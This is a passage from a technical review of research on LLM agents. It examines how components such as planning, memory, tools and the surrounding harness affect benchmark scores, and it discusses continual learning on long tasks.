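Yang and colleagues also used Shapley values to build a mixed workflow, choosing the model with the highest value for each component. The mixture beat the best single model in four domains and matched it in two. In mathematics it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B scored when used for all four components. The method calculates each model's values from workflows that combine it only with Llama 3 8B, so the values don't measure how well two stronger models work together.

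Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, and single removals are sometimes enough to rank components. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on teams of four to six agents running on GPT-5.4. Changing one agent at a time produced rankings similar to those from Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the type of change, and used between a half and a twelfth as many tokens. For removals, the rankings were more stable when the team had an essential member, such as the only agent that wrote code.

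The agreement was weak on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, where the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50. Two of the agents there had the same role, so removing either one did not hurt the team's performance. Asking a language model to predict how the team would do without a given agent was an unreliable shortcut. On tasks in the game *Minecraft*, the model's predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the real team failed.

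The ranking also depends on what the developer intends to do. Lu and colleagues looked for the agent whose instructions were most worth improving. Average success after the improvement was 44.2% when they chose the agent whose removal mattered most, and 48.0% when they tested better instructions on one agent at a time and chose the agent that gained most. An agent can be indispensable and still have little room for improvement. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' household agents needed vision but gained only moderately from perfect information about what they saw.

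### When a fuller agent does worse

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a section of the prompt. The planning section, for example, is an instruction to work out a strategy before each action. The main benchmark was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the reference answer.

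With Llama 3.1 8B, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions, and the complete set of components averaged 0.177. Tool use alone scored higher in eight of the ten. Four other versions, such as tool use with memory at 0.227, were statistically indistinguishable from tool use alone, so it was not clearly the best. But six of the ten larger sets that Liu repeated scored significantly lower than tool use alone.

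Planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, so adding it to a randomly assembled agent lowered the score on average. The effect was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where planning's value was −0.057. The best agent on GSM8K combined tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. It solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for the agent with every component and 22% for the agent with tool use alone. Reflection was the second most valuable component on GSM8K, although it added almost nothing on HotpotQA.

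Tool use had by far the highest Shapley value on both benchmarks, but those values are hard to interpret because the tool section of the prompt also told the model how to submit an answer. Versions without that section lacked both the tools and the instruction, which partly explains their very low scores. The translator that Khoeurn and colleagues studied also did two jobs, which caused the same problem.

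Several components contributed to the losses. Liu examined 19 questions that the tool-only agent answered well and the full agent got badly wrong. Planning disrupted 84% of them, memory and reflection 68% each, and structured reasoning 58%. On 13 of the 19, adding at least one of the components did no harm, while adding another made the agent fail.

The interference was weaker in more capable models:

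| Model | Tool use alone | All five components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten repetitions | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

Some components did help the 70B model. In single-run comparisons, adding reflection to tool use raised its score from 0.369 to 0.441 but lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212. The extra components made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, with most of the eight versions that Liu tried scoring almost the same.

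Liu measures interference differently, by comparing the full set of components with the best version tested. By that measure, the 70B model still does worse with the full set, scoring 0.372 against 0.441. This difference was not statistically significant, and the highest of 32 noisy scores will usually exceed any particular one of them even if the components have no effect. The comparison with tool use alone doesn't have that problem.

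It is unclear why the components interfere. Extra text of any kind may distract a small model. Liu argues against this because real components did far better than meaningless padding of the same length. But the padded versions scored about 0.03, as low as versions without tools, so the test doesn't show how padding would affect an agent with tools.

### Why an additive formula can fit so well

Liu fitted two formulas to the 8B model's 32 scores on HotpotQA. The first adds up a fixed effect for each component, regardless of which others are present, and explains 91.6% of the variation in the scores (R-squared). The second also has a term for each of the ten pairs of components, and explains 93.7%. To see which formula predicts better, Liu left out each score in turn and estimated it from the other 31. In this test, the additive formula explained 87.2% of the variation and the pairwise formula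 74.8%.

Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive and that developers can judge each component on its own. Liu also warns that a component's value depends on which other components are present. In 18 of the 20 largest cases where a component was worth more in a larger set than in a smaller one, the component did harm in the smaller set and helped in the larger one.

The two findings are compatible because tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation among the 32 scores. The 16 versions with tools average 0.204, and the 16 without average 0.043. The fixed effects of the other four components explain another 5%, which leaves about 8% for interactions and chance. The additive formula therefore captures only about two-fifths of the variation that tool use does not explain. It predicts very well whether a version will score near 0.2 or near 0.04, but it is a poor guide to which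 other components to combine with tools.

The pairwise formula's weak predictions are not good evidence against interactions either. The formula has 16 numbers to estimate from 32 noisy scores, so it partly fits the noise. An experiment with more questions per version might have favoured it.

The 18 changes of sign are also less certain than they appear, because they come from a single run of each version. In Liu's example, structured reasoning lowered the score of the tool-only agent from 0.284 to 0.217 but raised the score of an agent with planning, tools and reflection from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten repetitions, the version that scored 0.254 averaged 0.170, so most of that gain was probably luck.

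The evidence for another interaction is stronger. Over ten repetitions, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.018 and adding reflection lowered it by 0.040, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. If the losses had added up, the agent with both would have scored 0.175 instead of 0.220. The difference is about twice its standard error if the versions' results are independent, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

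If interactions are common, a developer who adds components one by one and stops when nothing helps may miss the best combination. In Liu's GSM8K experiment, tool use alone got 22% of problems right, adding reflection raised accuracy to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result. These scores contradict Liu's claim that the procedure would have stopped at tool use alone. Yang and colleagues' algebra results are a more reliable example of the risk, but for a developer who tests each upgrade only once, on the original agent. Even there, starting with the most valuable upgrade and retesting the others after each step would have led to the best version.

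### Short tasks, older models and one set of long runs

Most of these experiments provide little direct evidence about long-horizon agents. Liu allowed at most four reasoning steps per question, which leaves an agent little to remember or plan, so it is unsurprising that memory and planning did poorly there. The Lean agent with all its tools averaged seven to ten steps per theorem. In Yang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the agent had 15 actions to buy something, and their theorem-proving problems came from introductory university exercises.

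Many of the models are old too. Nearly all of Liu's data and the memory ablation by Zhang and colleagues come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024. Yang and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. The Lean experiment used GPT-5.2 and Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, both much closer to current models.

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to long-horizon work. It reports 4,016 completed runs, each limited to 24 hours, in which agents entered 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Every agent used DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline was a single agent that could look up documentation and similar solutions, and had ten rounds to write code, run it, look at the results and revise.

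On 75 past competitions, the baseline did well enough for a medal 52.4% of the time. The paper gives these results for changes to it:

| Version | Medal rate | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One round instead of ten | 18.7% | −33.7 points |
| Without retrieval | 41.2% | −11.2 |
| Three specialised agents instead of one | 44.1% | −8.3 |
| With a structured memory | 53.8% | +1.4 |
| With an explicit planning stage | 53.1% | +0.7 |
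| With memory and planning | 53.2% | +0.8 |
| With three agents, memory and planning | 43.1% | −9.3 |

The gains from memory and planning were not statistically significant. The results were similar on 25 competitions that were still open to entrants, where the agent's score was its percentile on the public leaderboard. Using a single round lowered the score by 34 points, using three agents lowered it by 8.5, and memory and planning each raised it by less than one.

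Repeated revision matters most in *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, as compiler feedback does in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*. In both experiments the agent runs its work, sees what went wrong and tries again. The conference's summary of the first paper attributes the gain mostly to protection against the buggy first drafts that language models tend to write. The first few rounds help most. Going from one round to three added 19.7 points, and going from three to ten added 14.0.

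Splitting the work among three agents created new ways to fail. One agent explored the data, another wrote the code and a third checked it, but they sometimes produced incompatible outputs or kept sending work back and forth. The share of runs without a valid entry rose from 10.3% to 18.0%. The percentile scores probably understate the harm from splitting the work because they leave out failed runs. The experiment tested only one way of organising a team, and others might coordinate better.

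Using three agents reduced performance by 9.3 points with three rounds, 9.4 with five and 8.3 with ten, so the effects of the number of agents and the number of rounds were nearly additive. However, the paper reports one negative interaction, in which agents with all three extra components did about 3 points worse than expected from the separate effects.

That interaction is doubtful. Another version in the paper, labelled "all components", has the same listed settings as the version with three agents, memory and planning, but it scored 38.7% instead of 43.1%. Either the two differ in some unlisted way, or chance can change a score by more than the supposed interaction. The 16 versions also cover only some of the possible combinations of settings. None of them tests three agents without retrieval, for example, so the experiment cannot show whether a team depends more on outside information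 than a single agent does.

Even these runs may be a weak test of memory and planning. Training a competition model can take hours while the agent makes no decisions, so a run can last most of a day and still contain only ten rounds of revision. The paper suggests that the agent's language model may already plan implicitly and keep track of earlier attempts in its context window. If so, a separate memory would add little until a run contained more attempts than the window could hold.

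## How much of the result comes from the model and how much from its harness

An agent's benchmark score depends on both its model and its harness. If one company reports 60% with its own model and harness and another reports 65% with different ones, the gap could come from either. An experimenter can separate the two effects by running every model in every harness on the same tasks.

### Reading a table of models and harnesses

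Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran such an experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects. Their minimal harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the success rates over two runs:

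| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The full harness averages 5.1 points above the overall mean. If models and harnesses did not interact, GLM-5.1 would score its own average plus 5.1 points in that harness, or 63.2%. It scored 65.5%, which is 2.3 points higher, while Kimi K2.6 scored 1.7 points lower than expected in the same harness. Measured by sums of squared differences, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation in the table, the model for 3%, and interaction and chance for the other 9%.

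*How good is your harness?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a statistical method for attributing variation in scores to models and harnesses. It applies the method to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

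*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests why some models work better with particular harnesses. Across 66 configurations, Kimi often issued malformed tool calls, and it scored highest on all three benchmarks in a harness called openJiuwen, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. GPT did best in a much leaner harness. The models started almost all repairs themselves, so performance depended heavily on whether the harness reported failures in a form the model could use.

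Some of the differences between harnesses on Terminal-Bench come from speed. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that, on a corrected version of the benchmark, switching from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered the scores of OpenAI models by up to 29.9 points. The difference disappeared when each task had a larger budget.

### The binding-constraint claim

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness is the binding constraint on long tasks when comparing frontier models of similar ability. They mean that the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model.

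One argument is that the model depends on the harness for its context and for feedback on errors. A better model makes fewer errors, but on this view it does not change how quickly a correction arrives or how well the context retains important facts. This probably understates what a model can do, since a model with shell access can write its own notes and run its own tests.

They also collect results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, the highest and lowest scores among six leading models were 4.9 points apart when all six used the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in that shared one.

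In their experiment, the harness also affected scores more than the model did. Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

The design favours this result, because they chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ. Leaving out the minimal harness reduces the ratio from 7.8 to a little over 3, which still favours the harness. They also count six reversals out of a possible nine in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one run in 200.

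### When the models differ more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, and the limit matters a great deal. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Eight of the models had similar averages, between 65.8 and 70.7 out of 100. Dividing up the variation in their published scores gives these shares:

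| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight similar models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Those eight and Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |

Among the eight similar models, the harness matters about as much as the model, as in *How good is your harness?*. Adding one weaker model, which averaged 57.2, raises the model's share from 31% to 71% with the same harnesses. Adding the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, increases the interaction because it scored 58 to 65 in five harnesses but only 26 and 34 in the other two. These percentages therefore describe the models and harnesses in the experiment and can't be assumed to hold for agents in general. Each combination ran only once, so chance may account for much of the last column.

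*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. However, each model ran only in Terminus-2 and its developer's harness, so the study compares developers' harnesses only indirectly.

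### Harness swaps and reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same agent. The study ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes, and so did a typical change of harness. Changing the model changed 26%.

On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models. The small gap is surprising because mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and does not manage its context. By contrast, the minimal harness in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment scored 10 points below the full one, possibly because they stopped every run after 50 steps. In Liu and Han's tests on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in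 mini-SWE-agent. A tight limit could therefore lower the score of a harness that would finish the task if given more steps.

Liu and Han did find large effects in some pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because it did not continue responses that reached the output limit. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would misjudge how well it works with the other.

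The harness does not necessarily matter more on longer tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models ranked in the same order on long AI research tasks in all three harness settings. Each model's best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores varied somewhat more, which suggests that the harness mainly affected how consistently a model reached its best result.

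### Training a model in its harness

These experiments combine finished models with finished harnesses, but developers can also train a model inside a harness. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer.

Their minimal harness described each tool in one line. A middle version also listed the tools that would work in the current situation, using information from the simulator. The rich harness added fuller descriptions of what each tool does and requires, and told the agent what it was carrying. The researchers trained small open models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm:

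| Training | Tested in the minimal harness | Tested in the rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | about 29% |
| In the minimal harness | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| In the rich harness | — | 77.9% |

The rich harness adds about 21 points to the untrained model, and training in the minimal harness adds 48. Together, these gains would bring the model to 77%, almost exactly its result after training in the rich harness. But adding the rich harness only after training made no difference. Whether the two gains add up therefore depends on which improvement comes first.

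GiGPO, a more precise training algorithm that gives separate credit to individual steps, raised the same model to 81.0% in the minimal harness and 86.9% in the rich one, so better training replaced much of the harness's benefit. The model trained in the rich harness still coped better with changes to its tools. When the researchers renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into five, it lost 17.3 points, while the model trained in the minimal harness lost 47.8.

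It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in other harnesses as in Anthropic's own Claude Code, though it should have done worse in them if training had tied it closely to Claude Code. It passed 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. *Finding the Right Fit* also found that models did not reliably do best in their developers' harnesses.

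### Planning without a language model

A harness can also do some of the reasoning. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) tested this in a version of *Battleship*. The agent had 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an 8-by-8 board and could ask up to 15 questions, but some of the information it received was wrong.

The simplest program kept track of where the ships might be and always fired at the most likely square. It won 50.0% of 54 games. A second program simulated the next step for each possible shot or question and chose the one expected to narrow down the possibilities most. It won 74.1%, and neither program called a language model.

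The confidence intervals for these two win rates overlap slightly, although Jung and Son say they do not: one ends at 62.9% and the other begins at 61.1%. The difference is still about 2.7 standard errors if the games are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the planner asked about 12 questions per game and the simpler program asked none, so the gain combines better planning with extra information. Testing a program that asks its questions at random would help to separate the two.

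Without the planning code, Llama 4 Scout won no games, GPT-5 nano won 29.6% and GPT-5 mini won 77.8%, which was about the same as the result with the planning code. Explicit code and a stronger reasoning model therefore led to similar results. The experiment did not include GPT-5 mini with the planning code, so it does not show whether combining them would work better.

Jung and Son added a small language model to a later version of the program. The model revised the plan on 4.3% of turns, and the agent won 53.7% of games, compared with 55.6% when ordinary code made the revisions. They conclude that the language model had only a small remaining role. This is weak evidence about stronger models. *Battleship* also particularly suits explicit planning because a program can list the possible positions and calculate their probabilities, and few long software tasks allow anything similar.

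### Do stronger models need less from the harness?

Some parts of a harness do become unnecessary, as Anthropic's context restarts did with Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 with three variants of Claude Code: one without its file-editing tools, one without its shell, and a year-old release. None changed the model's score by more than one task out of 45, though so small a test could easily miss a difference of several points. In Yao and colleagues' data, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses.

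GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in *Harness-Bench*, but the share of tasks it fully completed still varied by 9 points between harnesses. Choosing a separate harness for each model, instead of the best shared one, raised full completion by about 2.6 points on new tasks but barely changed average scores, which give partial credit. The harness may therefore matter more to users who need a finished product than average scores suggest.

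Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether stronger models gain more or less from a better harness. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, describe a study by Starace in which the most capable of five models gained most on the harder questions, contrary to the study's prediction. They also cite Hu and colleagues, who found that stronger models gained less on bug fixing but more on open-ended software work. Wang and Huang's own tests of four small models were inconclusive, because scores near the floor or ceiling could make the harness's advantage appear to grow or shrink with model size.

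Which model gains more from a harness depends on the scale of measurement. Without any training, the rich ALFWorld harness raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 28.1% to 68.3% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 1.3% to 13.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that more capable models gain more, which is true in percentage points. But the harness multiplied GPT-5 Mini's odds of success by 5.5 and Qwen2.5-3B's by 12, so the weaker model gained more on the log-odds scale.

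Even comparing each model's gain with its starting score can mislead, because an unlucky low score in the basic harness makes the model look weak and its later gain look large. *MultiVerse* (2026) corrects for this in 192 combinations of models, harnesses and task settings. Models that did worse in a basic harness still tended to gain more from a full one, but the relationship was too weak to predict which pairs would benefit.

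A harness may also remain useful after a model can carry out every step inside it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows mathematically that such a model may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. Replacing the harness could then take a larger model or more reasoning steps.

Whether a harness component becomes redundant as models improve probably depends on whether it corrects a model's habit, as the restarts did, or supplies information the model lacks. In ALFWorld, listing the available tools raised GPT-5 Mini's success by only 2.9 points, while the fuller descriptions and the note of what it was carrying added another 37.3. A stronger model could keep track of what it was carrying without the note, but it would still have to discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment if the harness did not explain them.

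## Memory and learning during runs that last hours or days

On a task that lasts for days, much of the useful information turns up only after the agent has started, so no harness can supply it in advance. Examples include which approach failed, where a file is, and what the client dislikes. The best-known argument that one missing ability holds agents back is that agents, unlike people, do not learn such things as they work.

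### The case for continual learning as the missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building language model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. Human editors had become extremely good over time, but the models stayed at 5, so Patel still hired people.

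Patel argues that better instructions would not fix this. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes were. Summaries of past work have the same weakness. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken effort to find, because the summary produced by compaction had left out the reason for it.

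Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But he thought solving continual learning would bring "a huge discontinuity" in the value of models, partly because copies could pool what they learned in different jobs. A later essay, excerpted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence is not imminent unless models soon learn on the job by themselves.

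The thesis could also explain the hazard curves, although the hazard data give it little support because they do not show whether anyone's failure rate falls during a task. A worker who learns a task while doing it should become less likely to fail as the hours pass, which would account for the low shape parameter *k* in METR's human data. On this reading, better models make fewer mistakes per hour, but only continual learning would bring their *k* down to the human level. An agent with a five-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task 5% of the time if *k* were 0.7, and 22% of the time at the human value of 0.37.

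Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that learning on the job is very useful but that something else limits agents on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents could not match programmers given three hours, which Greenblatt attributed to the agents' confusion and poor agentic skills. People also have little time to learn on the job in three hours. An agent can therefore lack an ability entirely without that being its current bottleneck.

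In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would release early versions within a year and need another five to ten years to reach the human level. Because he did not expect a sudden breakthrough, he expected no runaway gain for the first laboratory to make progress. He has since shortened the forecast.

### Facts, procedures and weights

An agent can keep what it learns in three ways. It can store a fact, such as the location of a diamond, and look it up later. It can store a procedure, as written instructions or a small program, so that it doesn't have to work out the method again. Or the developer can let experience change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model behaves differently without looking anything up. Patel's saxophone student needs something like this change in weights.

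Current agents rely on the first two. None of the agents in the experiments below changed its weights during a run. Developers update weights mostly between releases.

Several people have suggested ways to close that gap. Another reply to Patel cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a laboratory fine-tunes its model weekly, and later daily, on data from the model's own work. Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning if the agent noticed when something had gone well or badly and updated on it. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers both differences of degree. A conference talk, *Toward Continually Improving Long-Horizon Agents*, proposed using an agent's failures to generate practice environments that target its weaknesses.

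The experiments therefore can't show what learning through weights would add. They can show how far agents get without it.

### Twelve hours of work with feedback

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Each gives the agent at least 12 hours. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task.

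The agent gets feedback in two ways. In its own workspace it can run tests and simulations as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The researchers recorded the best score so far, averaged over three runs per task:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
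| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The models differed much more in how high they scored than in how their scores rose over time. Four of the five had reached about three-quarters of their final score after two hours. GLM-5.1 had reached 70% and kept improving for longer, which halved the gap between it and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.8 scored about as high in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in twelve, so the better model made up for having roughly ten fewer hours of experience.

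Averaged over all tasks, scores closely follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

score = ceiling / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time worked, *m* is the time at which the agent reaches half its ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Fitting this to the scores for Opus 4.8 gives a ceiling of about 55, an *m* of about 47 minutes and a β of about 0.9. With those values, another 12 hours would add less than two points. The same form fitted runs of up to 72 hours on a smaller set of tasks.

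Single runs are much less smooth. In one, GPT-5.5 reconstructed the signal from the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came after more than four hours, when the agent used feedback on each part of its answer to identify the motion of the two black holes as the part that carried the most weight in the total. It then concentrated on this and raised that part's score from 64 to 89.

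Newer models also raise their scores faster within a run. On 18 tasks where every model's first attempt scored about 7, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A larger share of the later models' submissions improved their scores. This suggests that learning on the job can improve without a breakthrough, but a more capable model would gain more in two hours even if it learned nothing about the task, because it gets more work done.

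### What carries over within a run

A rising best score could also come from luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. *EdgeBench* tested this with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, scored 36.1.

Experience was therefore worth about 7 points, but "experience" here includes the work itself, such as a half-finished program, which is worth keeping even if the agent learned nothing from writing it. A separate test on 14 tasks suggests that the files matter a great deal. The harness replaced the agent at least every two hours with a fresh copy that had only the files and a progress note. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 this way and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Results on single tasks swung by 20 points in both directions, so the small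 advantage for fresh copies may be chance, but average scores were no lower when the agent lost everything in its context window.

### Four parts of one memory

Su, Li and colleagues (2026) examined such a store of files in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*. Their agents played *Minecraft*, where they had up to 12,000 steps to mine a diamond and 36,000 to work towards killing the Ender Dragon. The harness saved every episode, including screenshots, and kept a searchable index of what had happened, where and when. The agent wrote its own notes, plans and procedures. From time to time it consolidated its experience by reviewing past episodes and revising what it had written, without changing the episodes themselves.

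Su and colleagues removed four parts of this memory, one at a time. For the index, they substituted a plain text search through a chronological log. The table gives the average number of milestones over three runs, out of 10 for the diamond and 24 for the dragon:

| Version | GPT-5.6-Sol, diamond | GPT-5.6-Sol, dragon | GPT-6-Astra, diamond | GPT-6-Astra, dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
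| Complete memory | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Without stored images | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Without the index | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Without written procedures | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | — |
| Without consolidation | — | — | 9.0 | 9.0 |

On the dragon task, the complete memory gave GPT-6-Astra 9.7 extra milestones. Removing just the images lost 6.3 milestones, removing just the index lost 6.7, and removing just consolidation lost 7.0. These losses add up to 20, about twice the whole gain, so the parts are complements, as the two memories in *STACKPLANNER* were on some benchmarks. For example, an index is more useful when it leads to a picture the agent can inspect.

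The size of these losses depends partly on the order of the milestones. They come roughly in sequence, so an agent that gets stuck at a hard one also misses those after it, and all three reduced versions got stuck at about the same place. The losses also depend on the memory's design. PRO-LONG, a rival memory that keeps only a text log, reached 11.0 milestones with GPT-6-Astra, and VISTA, which keeps images but has no searchable index, reached 12.7. Both did better than the versions of Su and colleagues' memory that lacked those same parts. An agent can evidently do without images or an index if the rest of its memory doesn't depend on them.

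The table also shows a second interaction, between memory and the model. On the dragon task, GPT-6-Astra was only 0.3 milestones ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol without lasting memory, but 5.3 ahead with the complete memory. The two improvements together gained 5 milestones more than the sum of their separate gains, and they were also complements on the multiplicative scale. A laboratory that tested the better model without memory would have concluded that the upgrade hardly mattered. The diamond task shows the reverse pattern, but GPT-6-Astra had already reached the maximum of 10 there.

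### Different tasks need different memories

In the *Minecraft* experiments, one long task uses every part of the memory. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 16 simulated robot tasks, most of which need one or two kinds of memory. A robot might have to recall which cup covers a cube, how many times it has swung an object, or what route a demonstration followed. Their system, SimpleARM, selects what to track based on the instruction and reads a record only when the next step depends on it.

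SimpleARM succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the best earlier method and 32.7% for a robot without memory. Removing one kind of record had very different effects on different tasks:

| Removed | Change where the robot uses the record | Change where it keeps the record but never reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | −68.0 points | −0.7 |
| Count of repetitions | −62.0 | 0.0 |
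| Objects pointed out in a demonstration | −44.7 | 0.0 |
| Tools for tracking which object is which | −49.0 | +1.5 |

Each kind of memory was decisive for a few tasks and nearly irrelevant to the others, so memory is not a single ability that could be the bottleneck for every task. Improving several kinds would raise the average score here by roughly the sum of their separate gains. In a single long task that needs them all, however, each improvement could still make the others more valuable.

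When to use a memory also mattered. When a language model chose freely what to look up at each step, success fell by 17.2 points on tasks with a relevant record and by 3.0 on the rest. Irrelevant memories sometimes replaced instructions that should have been based on what the robot could currently see.

Better memory would not prevent all of the robot's failures. Given the correct next subgoal at every step, it still failed 16% of the time because it could not carry out some of the movements. Even with that help, it inserted a peg correctly in only 15.6% of attempts. SimpleARM also erases its memory after every attempt, so it remembers within a task but learns nothing from one task to the next.

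### Do the gains compound?

If saved procedures cut the steps needed for every later task by 30%, the benefit is fixed, because the tenth task gains no more than the second. The gains compound only if experience makes further learning faster. For instance, the agent might use the steps it saves to acquire more procedures, which then make the next ones easier to acquire. Patel's "discontinuity" depends on something like this compounding.

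Su and colleagues measured the first kind of benefit. They gave new agents the procedures from an earlier life (one attempt at the game, from birth to death). The average number of steps fell by 30% for making an iron shield, 7% for climbing out of a hole and 26% for cooking meat. This shows that procedures transfer to new tasks, but not whether procedures from a second life would save more steps than those from the first.

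One run contains a chain of procedures, each of which let the agent reach things it could not have reached otherwise. After digging a staircase by hand, GPT-6-Astra wrote a procedure for cutting one step and called it 60 times. It broke the first diamond ore with the 27th use of another procedure. It used a third, written in its previous life, to build a bridge to a lava pool where it could mine obsidian. But this is a single run that the researchers chose to describe.

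Adding more stored facts improved success mostly in one jump. Su and colleagues gave new agents increasing amounts of an earlier agent's memory of the same world and asked them to find iron, diamond or gold. Success rose from 1 in 12 without the memory to 11 in 12 with all of it. Nearly all of the gain came when the memory included the ore's location. Agents whose memory stopped before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with no memory.

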